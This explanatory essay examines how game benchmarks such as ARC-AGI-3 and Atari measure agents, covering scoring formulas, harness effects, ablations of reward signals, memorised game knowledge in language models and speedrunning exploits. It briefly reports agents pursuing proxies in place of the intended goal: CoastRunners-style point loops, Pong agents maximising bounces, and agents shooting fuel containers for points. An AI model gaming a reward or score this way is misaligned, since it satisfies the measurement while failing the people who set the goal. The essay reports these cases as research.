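Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the agent took. An agent that matches the baseline scores 100 percent, one that takes twice as many actions scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. The designers squared the ratio because they thought half credit was too generous for an agent that needed twice as many actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) calls this a quadratic penalty on exploration. The description is fair, since players have to try things to learn the rules of these games, and the designers deliberately count those actions.

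Later levels carry more weight. In a game of five levels, the first counts for a fifteenth of the score and the last for a third. An agent that completes only the first four can score at most 66.7 percent, no matter how few actions it takes.

The rule does not count reasoning steps or tool calls, so an agent may deliberate for hours over each move without lowering its score, although the leaderboard shows the cost of a run separately. The designers also did not ask people to use few actions. They paid testers a fixed fee plus 5 dollars for each game they solved, however many actions it took, and their published instructions for AI models mention only winning.

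To save money, the Foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The Foundation calls the effect on scores negligible, because a level finished that slowly would earn no more than 4 percent. That is true of the level itself, but agents must play the levels in order, so an agent stopped on the first level also loses the other four, which hold fourteen-fifteenths of the score. The cutoff could considerably lower the score of an agent that learns slowly and then plays well.

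The rule changed soon after its launch in March 2026. The Decoder reported that the baseline was at first the second-best of ten human players. No level could earn more than 100 percent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that on April 14 the baseline became the median player and the cap rose to 1.15 times the baseline. Suppose five people finish a level in 20, 25, 40, 50 and 60 actions, and an agent takes 50. The same play would score 25 percent under the old baseline and 64 percent under the new one.

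ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the best possible action count unreachable, so the strict baseline partly rewarded luck. Also, people who easily beat the baseline on most levels still scored below 100 percent overall if they did badly on one. ARC Prize put the net effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI, which is small for people but about as large as the best model's entire score at launch, 0.5 percent.

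The new cap is also ambiguous. In the Foundation's paper, the formula limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, so a level can earn up to 132 percent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* instead limits the level score to 115 percent, as does *VISTA* (2026), a paper that used the official scoring program. Under the first formula, an agent that reaches the cap on the first four of five levels could use about 68 percent more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100 percent for the game. Under the second, it could use only about 20 percent more.

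A forum commenter, momom2, argues that the metric guarantees high human scores, punishes anything below human efficiency and hides anything above it. The first complaint has some merit, because the baseline for each level comes only from people who completed it. In one public game, only 2 of 12 players solved every level. When the Foundation says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that at least two people solved each one. An average tester would score well below 100. But momom2 exaggerates in calling the metric close to a binary test of matching the best human, since an agent that needs 20 percent more actions than the baseline still earns 69 percent.

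The complaint that the cap hides superhuman play has become more pressing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels and scored up to 99.9 percent. The designers capped the score for each level partly to stop a two-action exploit in a twenty-action level from dominating the average. But the cap also leaves almost no room for a later model to score higher than Astra, even if it plays better.

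Astra's score also depended on the choice of harness, which isn't part of the scoring formula. The harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model remembers between moves. Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its earlier reasoning and compressed long conversations. Those last two features are the settings OpenAI meant in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its July complaint about an earlier model's low scores.

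Either choice is defensible, because the standard harness treats every model alike and the other lets a model work more as its maker intended. But scores from the two are not comparable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9 percent with 7.8 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness.

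## Measuring how much of an agent's performance the designer supplied

Comparing Astra's scores under two harnesses is a simple kind of ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove one ingredient, keep everything else the same and measure how far performance falls. An evaluator can also ablate a scoring rule by taking the points away, training a new agent on whatever is left and measuring how well it plays.

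### A ladder of comparisons

An agent can lose the score and still get a lot of help from the designer, so one comparison is rarely enough. Five agents make a useful ladder:

| Agent | What earns reward in training | What the designer still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing, it presses buttons at random | The controls and the physics |
| Survival only | Each step it stays alive | The rule about what ends play |
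| Curiosity only | Seeing things it predicted badly | The layout of the levels |
| Final goal only | Winning or finishing | The goal |
| Full score | Every event that earns points | The goal, the steps towards it and their prices |

Whatever the agents trained on, the evaluator marks them all by the game's ordinary score. (A program that somebody wrote by hand, of the kind that exists for the dungeon game NetHack, can serve as another rung.) The retained share is the part of the full-score agent's lead over random play that survives the ablation:

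retained share = (ablated score − random score) / (full score − random score)

*Mega-Reward* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses this formula to compare agents that never receive the score with agents that train on it. The formula subtracts the random score because some games give points for almost anything. In Crazy Climber, random play earns about 10,780 points and a human tester about 35,830, according to the reference figures in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

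In a hypothetical game, random play earns 200 points and an agent trained on the full score earns 3,200. An agent rewarded only for survival earns 2,000. Subtracting the random score from both agents' totals gives it a retained share of 1,800/3,000, or 60 percent. An agent rewarded only for curiosity earns 1,700, or 50 percent. An agent rewarded only for finishing never finishes and stays at 200, or 0 percent. The designer's points therefore added 40 percent of the full-score agent's gain over random play, beyond what the survival reward achieved alone.

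These shares already add up to 110 percent because they overlap. In a bat-and-ball game, an agent rewarded for staying alive and an agent rewarded for seeing new patterns of bricks both learn to hit the ball, so that skill is counted in both shares.

The ingredients of an agent's performance can also depend on each other. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put agents in a maze of nine rooms, starting in the room farthest from the goal. When the only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, the agents didn't find it in any trial. With a curiosity reward added, they typically learned to reach it every time. The goal reward produced no success on its own, but that doesn't mean it was unimportant.

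Suppose a designer supplies two ingredients. Removing either one lowers the agent's performance by 100 percent if it needs both, and by nothing if either is enough, so the losses add up to 200 percent in the first case and 0 in the second. To get figures that do add up, an evaluator can train an agent on every combination and average what each ingredient contributes over all the orders of adding them. This average is called the Shapley value. But a rule with ten parts would need 1,024 training runs. The method also gives each ingredient 50 percent in both of the cases above, which hides the most useful finding, whether the agent needs both ingredients or only one. Reporting the raw scores of all the combinations is usually better.

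The share means little unless both agents use the same learning algorithm and amount of training. It also becomes erratic when the full-score agent barely beats random play, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

### Playing without the score

Burda and colleagues trained curiosity-driven agents in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a version of Pong with a learning agent on both sides, two simulated robot tasks and two 3D mazes. The agents got no game reward in training and no signal that an episode had ended. The researchers looked at the game score only afterwards, to see how well the agents played.

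Each agent had a second network that predicted what would come next, given the current screen and the agent's action. The reward was the squared error of the prediction, so familiar places gave little reward and unfamiliar places gave more until the network learned them too. Predicting raw pixels worked badly, probably because small irrelevant details made up most of the error, so the network predicted a compressed description of the screen instead. One kind of description came from a network with fixed random weights (random features). Another came from a network trained to infer the action taken between two successive screens (inverse-dynamics features). This second kind tends to keep information about the things an agent can affect.

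Curious agents using inverse-dynamics features collected more points than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games, and those using random features did so in 70 percent. The paper's appendix gives 71 and 67 percent for most of the training period. In some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random play.

An agent whose habits had nothing to do with the points would presumably beat random play in about half the games, so beating it in 36 of 48 is a real but moderate effect. Burda and colleagues add that curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score in some cases. In Super Mario Bros., the agent found 11 levels, secret rooms and several bosses to defeat after the researchers increased the number of parallel copies of the game from 128 to 2,048. The game and the reward stayed the same, so the improvement came from more experience per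 update.

Breakout shows why curiosity can earn points. The player bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, and each brick the ball hits disappears and adds to the score. The remaining pattern becomes more complicated as bricks disappear, so a curious agent keeps hitting them and collects points as a by-product.

Pong shows the limits of judging an agent by its score. The agent's rallies kept getting longer while its points levelled off, because it was maximising bounces of the ball. With curious agents on both sides, the rallies eventually became so long that they broke the emulator. An evaluator who saw only the score would call the agent mediocre, although it had become very good at keeping the ball in play.

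### How the end of an episode reveals the goal

Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal because it can leak the designer's goal. Most Atari games end when the player fails. In Breakout, rewarding an agent with 1 for every step alive and 0 on death is enough to produce a high score, even though the reward doesn't include points, because the agent can survive only by returning the ball. With negative rewards, the agent instead tries to end the episode as quickly as it can.

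A curious agent picks up the same information even if nobody rewards survival. Its reward is a squared error, which is never negative, so an ending can only cost it something. Suppose it earns 0.1 a step and the discount factor is 0.99. Carrying on for ever is worth 10, and an ending is worth 0, so dying costs 10. If the training program treats death as one more event and play simply restarts, the agent goes back to an opening it knows well. Say it earns 0.02 a step there for a hundred steps and 0.1 a step after that. The restart is worth about 4.9, and dying costs only about half as much. (The numbers are again invented.)

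The agents in the study still avoided dying, because death sent them back to scenes they could already predict. So the designer still influenced the agents after the reward signal was removed. Making failed players start again from the beginning makes failure boring, and a curious agent learns to avoid it.

Environment builders also give agents goals unintentionally. Ending DQN's training episodes at each lost life taught the agent to value lives, even in games whose scoring doesn't reward keeping them. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) measured how much this kind of help improved the performance of Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN. They hid the loss of lives, gave the agent all 18 console actions instead of only the useful ones, and made the console repeat the previous action a quarter of the time so that the agent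 could not memorise a fixed sequence. On a scale where 100 percent is the human world record, Rainbow's median score fell from 4.20 to 2.61 percent.

The drop of 1.59 points is nearly as large as the 1.8 points that separated Rainbow from DQN under equal conditions. The environment builder's choices therefore affected the score about as much as several years of better algorithms. The three changes were made together, so nobody can say which one mattered most, and some of the drop may come from reporting an average over training instead of the best policy found.

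### Who arranged the novelty?

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in so many games because designers are good at guiding players through a space. In a well-made game, players see something new when they make progress and something old when they fail. On this view, removing the score leaves much of the designer's guidance in the levels, so the share of performance that a curiosity-only agent retains is still partly the designer's work.

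Another interpretation credits more of the performance to the agent's own drive. Song and colleagues built an agent that seeks control instead of novelty. It earns reward when its past actions influence more of the screen, even indirectly, as when a gun controls a bullet that destroys an enemy. In 8 of 18 Atari games, the agent did much better without any game score than a standard learning algorithm trained on the score, and it came close in 2 more. Song and colleagues conclude that their reward is as informative as the ones people designed.

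They also masked the on-screen score, which removed another way for score information to reach the agent. Digits that change when the agent acts are both new and controllable, so an agent without access to the points could still learn to pursue them through the display.

Some of their raw scores show how much depends on the choice of substitute. The percentages below use the retained-share formula with a human tester in place of the full-score agent:

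| Game | Curiosity only | Share of human tester | Control only | Share of human tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 145.3 | 499% | 225.3 | 776% |
| James Bond | 603 | 210% | 3,223 | 1,167% |
| Pong | −8.2 | 35% | −3.3 | 49% |
| Kung-Fu Master | 3,042 | 12% | 352 | 0.4% |
| Seaquest | 422 | 0.8% | 645 | 1.4% |
| Demon Attack | 69 | −5% | 10,294 | 558% |

A low retained share shows that one substitute for the designer's points failed, but another might succeed. In Demon Attack, testing only curiosity would suggest that the agent needs the designer's points for everything, while testing only control would suggest that it hardly needs them. The ranking reverses in Kung-Fu Master, where curiosity does far better than control.

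These results don't settle the dispute. Games tend to award points for hitting, shooting and collecting, all of which increase a player's control over the screen, so control may coincide with points for the same reason that novelty does. A better test would keep the agent's drive fixed and rearrange the levels so that the new and controllable things lie away from the points. If performance collapsed, that would show the original layout had been responsible for it. Neither team did this with the Atari games, although Burda and colleagues came close when they put a television in their maze and let the agent change the channel. The unpredictable pictures drew the agent's attention and drastically slowed its progress to the goal.

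Song and colleagues also raise an objection to the whole method. If someone reversed the score, so that every gain became a loss, an agent trained without the score would behave exactly as before and probably do worse than random. In the invented game above, random play would earn −200 and the curious agent −1,700. An agent trained on the reversed score might learn to finish on 0, which would put the curious agent's retained share at −750 percent.

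They call this a possible bug in the definition of the problem and move on. It is a serious bug for anyone who wants to measure general intelligence with such results. But it is roughly what a measure of the designer's contribution should detect, because curiosity earns a high score only where a designer decided to reward the things a curious player does.

### People without a score

People can also play without a score. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 adults and 26 children aged eight and over with learning agents in Crafter, a simplified Minecraft-style game. The players watched a short video about the controller buttons and then explored for up to 20 minutes. Nobody told them the aim, and the screen showed no score. The researchers counted how many of the game's achievements, such as making a tool, each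 player unlocked and measured how much of the map they visited.

Two of the agents trained only on exploration rewards, one for information gain and one for visiting varied situations. A third had a reward that the researchers wrote for this game: 1 point for each new achievement in an episode, and a tenth of a point for gaining or losing health. Adults beat both exploration agents on all five measures. The third agent beat the exploration agents on most measures, but matched the adults only on the average number of achievements per episode, the measure closest to its reward.

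The gap between the exploration agents and the third agent is a fair estimate of what the reward's designers supplied, since the training was otherwise alike. The gap between adults and agents is harder to attribute. Agents needed more than a hundred times as much interaction with the game to reach similar scores, but 54 percent of the adults and 77 percent of the children had already played Minecraft and knew what a pickaxe was for. Past experience gives a person some of the guidance that a designed reward gives an agent.

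The study gives some support to Song and colleagues' choice of control as a drive. Human players' achievement scores rose with the variety of situations they met and with their influence over the game, but not with information gain, which is the closest of the three to curiosity. The sample is small, and a correlation can't show what the players were trying to do, because skilled players would have more influence whatever their motive.

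Game makers count on this kind of knowledge. Toromanoff and colleagues give the example of River Raid, where shooting a fuel container earns points at once but flying over it lets the player go on longer. A person knows that a plane needs fuel, and the score is a useful guide only to players who already know this. The agents shot the containers for the points, ran out of fuel and died quickly.

### Against which human?

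The table of Atari scores above used the field's usual measure, the human-normalised score, which sets random play at 0 percent and a human tester at 100. The score depends heavily on which human is tested, though evaluators often read it as a measure of skill. Bellemare and colleagues' best learning agent scored 665 points in Seaquest. Its normalised score would be about 680 percent against their beginner, who scored 156, but 1.4 percent against the tester normally used, who scored 42,055.

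That tester was not among the best players either. Toromanoff and colleagues put world records for 58 Atari games, taken from Twin Galaxies, on the same scale. The median record was about 4,400 percent, compared with about 200 percent for Rainbow, so an agent that was "superhuman" by the usual measure typically scored far below the best humans. When Toromanoff and colleagues set the world record as 100 percent instead, their own improved version of Rainbow had a median of 3.1 percent.

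Even that figure depends on how long the agent is allowed to play. Many evaluators stopped play after 5 or 30 minutes, while people had set records over several hours. The improved agent beat no records in 5 minutes of play, one in 30 minutes and four with no limit. In an easy game where the agent never dies, the score grows with the time allowed. Reward clipping, by contrast, held agents back in games such as Bowling, where they learned to avoid strikes.

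Agents have improved greatly since then. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, dates success across the standard set of 57 Atari games to 2020, when Agent57 beat the human tester in every one. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, puts the agent's mean score at about 126 percent of the world record, but also calculates that its 100 billion frames of training amount to 52.7 years of continuous play.

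In the later results reported in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the leading agent, LBC, has a mean of 11,236 percent on the human-normalised scale, while human world records average about 123,000 percent. On the record scale, with each game capped so that a few huge scores can't dominate the average, LBC reaches 76.67 percent and no agent has passed 80. Agent57's mean could exceed 100 percent because it was uncapped. LBC's scores also vary widely between games. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023), the paper that introduced LBC, lists 1,000,000 points for the agent in Seaquest, nearly 24 times the human tester's score, and 15,100 in Private Eye, about 22 percent of the tester's score.

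Generalist models, which handle many tasks at once, are much weaker in some games. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that one such model, JAT, reaches 1 percent of the tester's score in Asteroids and 2 percent in Beam Rider, but 772 percent in Boxing.

The choice of reference can distort a retained share as badly as it distorts a claim of superhuman play. The curious Breakout agent's share is 499 percent against the human tester but 18 percent against Agent57, which scored 790 according to *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026). The curious agent trained for only 80 million steps, so the 18 percent mixes the loss of the score with the loss of nearly all the training. Neither percentage is a proper retained share, which requires training the same algorithm for the same time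 with the score switched on.

All these scales also count points, so the top-ranked agent is the one that earns the most, which may not be what the game maker wanted most. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' behavior with goals drawn from the games' manuals. Agents trained on the score mostly dealt with threats in Kangaroo, neglecting climbing and collecting fruit, and mostly shot enemies in Seaquest. The researchers got a more even spread of skills by giving each skill its own reward, which a language model wrote after reading the manual, so the designer's intent reached the agent through the manual as well as the score.

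### Language models: the scorer, the starting point and memory

The designer's contribution is harder to measure for language models, because their training data includes text about many of the games. The evaluator may also give them help that a table of final results does not show. Fujinuma and colleagues measured both effects in SpeedrunBench.

In one setting, a model edits a complete list of controller inputs, submits it and learns whether the run reached the goal and in how many frames. If the run fails, the evaluator still reports how far it went, so the model gets some guidance even here. The model has 200 turns and may start from nothing or from a working run, which the researchers call a seed. In another version, it can also test up to 200 candidate runs within each turn before submitting one.

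For the first level of SuperTux, an open-source platform game, the seed took 9,498 frames. The table gives the final number of frames, with fewer being better:

| Model | From nothing, no testing | From the seed, no testing | From the seed, with testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 1,847 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
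| GLM 5.2 | Never finished | 8,887 | 2,228 |

Starting from the seed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro saved only 70 frames without testing. When it could test against the scorer, it came within 7 percent of the world record. The model and the seed were the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from access to the scorer. With 200 turns of up to 200 tests each, the model could make as many as 40,000 tries. Someone who read only the last column might credit the model's insight for a result that owed a great deal to trial and error.

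But reading only the last two columns would overstate the scorer's contribution. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 1,918 frames with no seed and no testing. The slow seed made its result worse, and the scorer mostly reversed that loss. GLM 5.2, however, finished without testing only because it had the seed. Since the seed hurt one model and helped the other, no single figure for its contribution would be right.

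A good starting solution can supply nearly all of an agent's performance. Fujinuma and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a 2003 tool-assisted run of Super Mario Bros. that takes 18,834 frames, and after 200 turns the model returned a run three frames faster. The new run's time was excellent, but almost all of the play came from the person who made the original.

To test for memory, they paired Pokémon Blue with Tuxemon, an open-source game of the same type that appears far less often in the text that models train on. Ten models tried to improve a seed for each game, without testing. Every model found a faster Pokémon run, but none improved by more than 1 percent. In Tuxemon, the best two improved by 6.9 and 5.9 percent, but four of the ten never submitted a run that reached the first gym. The models' rankings in the two games had a correlation of −0.18.

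As Fujinuma and colleagues say, this is consistent with the models having seen popular games in training, but the evidence is thin. With ten models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.65 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance. The Pokémon improvements were also so small that ranking them means little. The seeds differed too, and an edit may simply break a Tuxemon run more easily than a Pokémon run.

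Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *GameBoyWorlds*. They first asked leading models how to progress through four Pokémon games. The models gave the steps of the official games, Red and Crystal, almost perfectly, but got less than 30 percent right for two fan-made games, Brown and Prism. An agent built on Gemini 3.6 Flash then played the games. On the first screen of Red, it planned to trigger a scene with Professor Oak by walking out of town, a plan it could not have gotten from the screen. Within 100 rounds it had obtained its first Pokémon, beaten its rival and reached the next city. In Brown, the same agent never left the starting town.

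Most of that difference must come from training data, since the model, the software around it and the controls were the same. Some of it may come from the agent applying what it remembers about Red to Brown. In Brown the professor lives in the next town, so an agent that expects to find its first Pokémon close to home will look in the wrong place. Either way, the agent's progress in Red is poor evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar game.

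Training agents to explore didn't make up for the missing knowledge. Ashok and colleagues trained agents to seek new screens in five Game Boy games, then had a language model turn the agents' discoveries into written advice. When a model used this advice on 500 short tasks across ten games, including the five training games, its success rate rose only from 40.7 to 41.5 percent, and it fell in some games. They also explain why published runs of Pokémon can look much better than their results. In one well-known run, the harness read the walkable squares from the game's memory, so the model didn't have to identify them from the picture.

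## What speedrunning exploits show

Speedrunners ignore the game maker's score and measure only the time it takes to finish. In Nintendo's Super Mario Bros. (1985), Mario runs and jumps through eight worlds to rescue a princess and collects coins for points, but a speedrunner has no use for the coins. Even this simpler-looking rule requires someone to decide what counts as finishing, when the clock runs and what a player may do in between. Runners make these decisions in public and revise them when someone finds a new exploit, so they have left a detailed record of how people attack and defend a scoring rule.

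### Categories

A popular game usually has several speedrun categories, each with its own rules and leaderboard. In *Automating Speedrun Routing*, Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks (2021) explain that a game's players settle the rules among themselves, often by poll, and prove their times with video. The website speedrun.com has the largest collection of leaderboards.

| Category | What the runner must do | Glitches |
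|---|---|---|
| Any% | Get from a defined start to a defined end | Usually allowed |
| 100% | Complete every objective first | Usually allowed |
| Glitchless | Finish by techniques the players accept as normal | Banned |
| Tool-assisted | Prepare the inputs frame by frame and have software play them back | Usually allowed |

Any% gets its name because the runner may finish with any percentage of the game complete, but it still has rules about how they play. Speedrun.com bans tampering with the hardware in every game, and the human leaderboards for Super Mario Bros. also ban pressing left and right together, which most controllers don't normally permit. Tool-assisted runs may use this trick. Speed Demos Archive's *Super Mario Bros./Any% Strategy* lists two such runs by the same author, one at 4:54.28 without the trick and one at 4:54.03 with it, so the trick saves about a quarter of a second.

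For 100% runs, players have to agree on what "every objective" means. If the game displays a completion percentage, they usually accept it, and so return to the game maker's list of what matters. Glitchless runs are harder to define because players must first agree on what a glitch is, which philosophers also dispute. Some communities avoid the problem by listing the techniques they allow or ban.

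A category can also make a bizarre strategy worthwhile. In Super Mario 64, a three-dimensional game from 1996, the program stores Mario's position as a number with a very wide range but converts it to one with a smaller range when checking for collisions. If Mario moves fast enough, he can reach places far outside the level that the program treats as part of it. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that building up the speed takes 12 hours. That delay would ruin an any% run, but the strategy helps in categories where runners try to press buttons as few times as possible.

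### When the clock runs

Speedrun.com's *Moderation Rules* require every category to specify when timing starts and ends. According to Epicness1o1's *The Beginner's Guide to Any%*, the clock in Super Mario Bros. starts when the number 400 appears on the first level's countdown. It stops when everything that moves vanishes from the screen after Mario touches an axe in the last level. Twin Galaxies used to start timing when the player pressed the start button and count only whole seconds, according to Speed Demos Archive's *Super Mario Bros./Notable Runs*.

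Timing for tool-assisted runs starts at reset, 197 frames earlier than for human runs. A frame is one refresh of the screen, about a sixtieth of a second. TASVideos, which publishes tool-assisted runs, therefore gives two times for one run: 4:57.543 from power-on and 4:54.265 under the human rule. The difference of 3.3 seconds is much larger than the margins runners now compete over. *Super Mario Bros. Speedrunners Are 0.1 Seconds Away From Perfection* (Walker, 2026) reported that the best human run in August 2026 was six frames from a perfect one. By November a runner had come within two frames, according to *Super Mario Speedrunner In Full Cosplay Comes 2 Frames Shy* (Velasco, 2026).

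When a player finishes a level, the game moves on only at fixed intervals of 21 frames. Epicness1o1 compares this to catching a bus: a player who reaches the stop slightly sooner still leaves on the same one. Someone who plays a level 20 frames faster may therefore gain nothing. Single frames count only in the last level, where the player doesn't have to wait for the next interval. An agent rewarded for its final time would have the same problem, because most small improvements would leave its reward unchanged.

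Runners also choose between real time and in-game time, which the game measures. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Leaderboard Rules* use real time, starting the clock with a new file and keeping it running while the player saves or resets. *Clarification About Timing*, a forum answer about a racing game, explains that times for full-game runs include menus and loading, while single races use the time the game displays at the end. Real time puts players with slow machines at a disadvantage, which some communities reduce by starting the clock only when loading ends. In-game time avoids this problem but depends on the game's clock, which can be wrong.

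### Four exploits, step by step

In Super Mario 64, a turtle called Koopa the Quick races Mario to a flagpole. Forward and colleagues describe how a player can win in zero seconds:

1. Mario passes near Koopa in mid-air, which triggers the race.
2. The program waits for Mario to land before it starts the timer.
3. Mario flies into a cannon, which fires him into another, so he crosses the level without landing.
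4. He lands at the flagpole, where the race starts and ends at once.

The timer correctly shows that no time passed between its start and its end, but it doesn't measure the race. A real-time stopwatch would have counted the flight. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, in which a program checks whether an action should happen, runs other code, and then performs the action even though the reason for it no longer holds.

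The same game has a yellow rabbit that Mario can pick up, and players use it to get through locked doors. While Mario holds the rabbit, the program checks that he is inside the permitted area. Mario and the rabbit together take up more room than Mario alone, so when he puts it down, the program shifts him backwards by a few pixels, but it doesn't check his position again. A player who stands with Mario's back to a door and puts down the rabbit can therefore push him through it, into rooms that normally stay locked until later in the game.

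The wall jump in Super Mario Bros. depends on the order of two operations that each work on their own. In every frame, the program first moves Mario according to his speed, even if a wall is in the way, and then pushes him out of anything he has entered. When Mario runs into a brick wall, he is therefore slightly inside it for a moment. Each brick counts as a separate surface, so the brick under his foot can serve as a floor. If the player presses jump at that moment, the program detects a block below Mario and lets him jump again before it corrects his position. Speed Demos Archive recommends the trick for the last level.

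In Super Mario World, a 1990 game, speedrunners can jump straight to the closing credits. A player known as SethBling did this on a real console in January 2015, in about six minutes (passerby, 2015, *A very specific sequence of weird tricks that Bowsers HATE*). freek.dev's *Reprogramming Super Mario World* explains the method. The console keeps a table of the horizontal positions of objects on the screen, and a glitch makes it run that table as program code. By moving turtle shells to exact places, the player fills the table with numbers that work as instructions for switching from normal play to the credits.

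SethBling later cut the time to 45 seconds. Forward and colleagues explain that in this version the player arranges objects on the first level to put a particular memory address where a faulty routine will pick it up. The program then jumps to that address, which holds the credits sequence, and the game ends before Mario has completed a level.

A run that skips to the credits is valid under the any% rule because it goes from the defined start to the defined end. But the credits were a proxy for having played through the game, and here they show only that the program displayed them. TASVideos faced this problem with demonstrations in which players run their own code. Under its rules, such a run "must still appear to complete the game", though it may substitute its own ending if that ending suits the game.

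A tool-assisted run of Super Mario Bros. 3 reaches the end in 0.78 seconds. Masterjun and ais523 (2019) say in *Submission #6466* that it exploits the workaround for a hardware bug. Playing certain sounds could garble the console's reading of the controller, so programmers made many games read the controller repeatedly until two readings in a row matched. The first Super Mario Bros. doesn't have this workaround, so the trick doesn't work there.

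### The Super Mario Bros. discovery of 2026

Arbitrary code execution means using ordinary play to make a game run the player's own instructions. In April 2026, Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* reported that players had achieved it in the original Super Mario Bros., forty years after the game's release.

The search began with an accident. In March 2025, somebody playing The Lost Levels, the game's Japanese sequel, posted a clip of a crash. Within days, runners had reproduced it and built a way to warp to the ending, according to GamesRadar+'s *super mario bros 2 player crashes the game*. The programmer threecreepio then looked for something similar in the original, fully expecting to find that it was impossible. After months of dead ends, a group of specialists joined in at the end of the year, and together they found this route:

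1. The player finishes the game once. In the second playthrough, beetles replace the walking mushrooms, and a beetle turns to face Mario when it lands.
2. The player enters the Minus World, a glitched underwater level. In the version released on disk, it reads part of the game's program code as a list of enemies, which includes many copies of the boss, Bowser.
3. The player leads a beetle towards a Bowser so that only one place remains in the program's table of enemies. Bowser needs two. The program looks for a second place beyond the end of the table and overwrites the first zero it finds there.
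4. After this has happened twice, the console starts running code from the connections to its graphics chip. The height of a nearby squid determines the instruction it finds.
5. With the squid at the right height and Luigi as the character, that instruction alters one byte of the code for power-ups.
6. The player resets the console, starts level 3-1 and releases a mushroom from a block. The console now runs button presses as code, and twelve frames of them are enough to start the ending.

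The Super Mario Bros. ACE trick takes at best 5 minutes 15 seconds, about 20 seconds slower than playing normally, according to HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years*. It works only on the disk version. The team got it to work on a real console at least three times, but not reliably, because the result depends partly on how the processor and graphics chip happen to line up when the console is turned on.

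People had studied this game about as thoroughly as any, and a complete listing of its code was available. A writer called -7, in *Super Mario Bros. 1 ACE FAQ*, had correctly warned before the discovery that the game was not too simple for such an exploit. Evaluators should not put much trust in a game's lack of known exploits. A search that rewarded only faster times would have discarded this exploit. The group spent a year on it because they wanted to know whether it could be done.

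### What 237 glitches have in common

These famous cases may not be typical. Forward and colleagues took a broader sample of 237 glitches in four Mario games from lists on a fan wiki. They reproduced all but three of the glitches in the first three games, but relied on other people's demonstrations for Super Mario 64 because they lacked the skill to perform its glitches themselves. They assigned each glitch one of 32 codes for the programming weakness behind it, and grouped the codes under a standard classification of software errors.

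| Kind of weakness | Super Mario Bros. (1985) | Super Mario Bros. 3 (1988) | Super Mario World (1990) | Super Mario 64 (1996) | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and state | 9 (28%) | 22 (41%) | 14 (39%) | 62 (54%) | 107 (45%) |
| Error handling | 4 (12%) | 11 (20%) | 6 (17%) | 25 (22%) | 46 (19%) |
| Input handling | 16 (50%) | 15 (28%) | 5 (14%) | 6 (5%) | 42 (18%) |
| Other | 3 (9%) | 6 (11%) | 11 (31%) | 22 (19%) | 42 (18%) |
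| Total | 32 | 54 | 36 | 115 | 237 |

Time and state covers programs that do things in the wrong order or act on out-of-date information. The wall jump, the zero-second race and the rabbit all belong here. So does a glitch in which Mario dies while climbing a vine and, when the level restarts, is still climbing a vine that is no longer there. Error handling covers situations nobody planned for, in which the program carries on as best it can. Input handling includes numbers that grow too large for the space the program gives them: a player with 128 lives who loses one gets a game over. (The paper's text attributes a third of the glitches to input handling, but its own counts give 18 percent.)

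Between 1985 and 1996, input handling fell from half of the glitches to a twentieth, while time and state rose from 28 percent to 54. Forward and colleagues suggest that Nintendo's programmers gained experience and better tools, so they made fewer basic errors. Meanwhile, the games grew from about 8,000 lines of code to over 600,000, with far more states to keep track of. This explanation is plausible, but four games are too few to separate the effects of experience from those of the move to three dimensions, which came with a larger team and a new console. Super Mario 64 also supplies almost half of the sample. Without it, time and state accounts for 37 percent of the glitches and input handling for 30, so the overall ranking is much less clear than it appears in the last column.

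The most interesting glitches for scoring rules are the 14, or 6 percent of the total, that Forward and colleagues call "correct but surprising" because the program probably does what its makers wrote. In Super Mario 64, for example, a player can collect unlimited coins by repeatedly destroying the flames that Bowser breathes. The CoastRunners lagoon would also belong in this group. The true share of such cases is probably higher than 6 percent, because people list something as a glitch when the game seems to be malfunctioning, and a target that reappears on schedule doesn't look like a malfunction.

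The study also shows less about speedrunning than its summary implies. The paper describes the glitches as ones that speedrunners exploit, but the list includes many that no runner would want, such as losing the game with 127 lives left. The wiki contains the glitches that fans thought worth recording. Forward and colleagues worked from what they saw on the screen, not the source code, so the causes they give are informed guesses. They admit that some glitches may belong in other groups.

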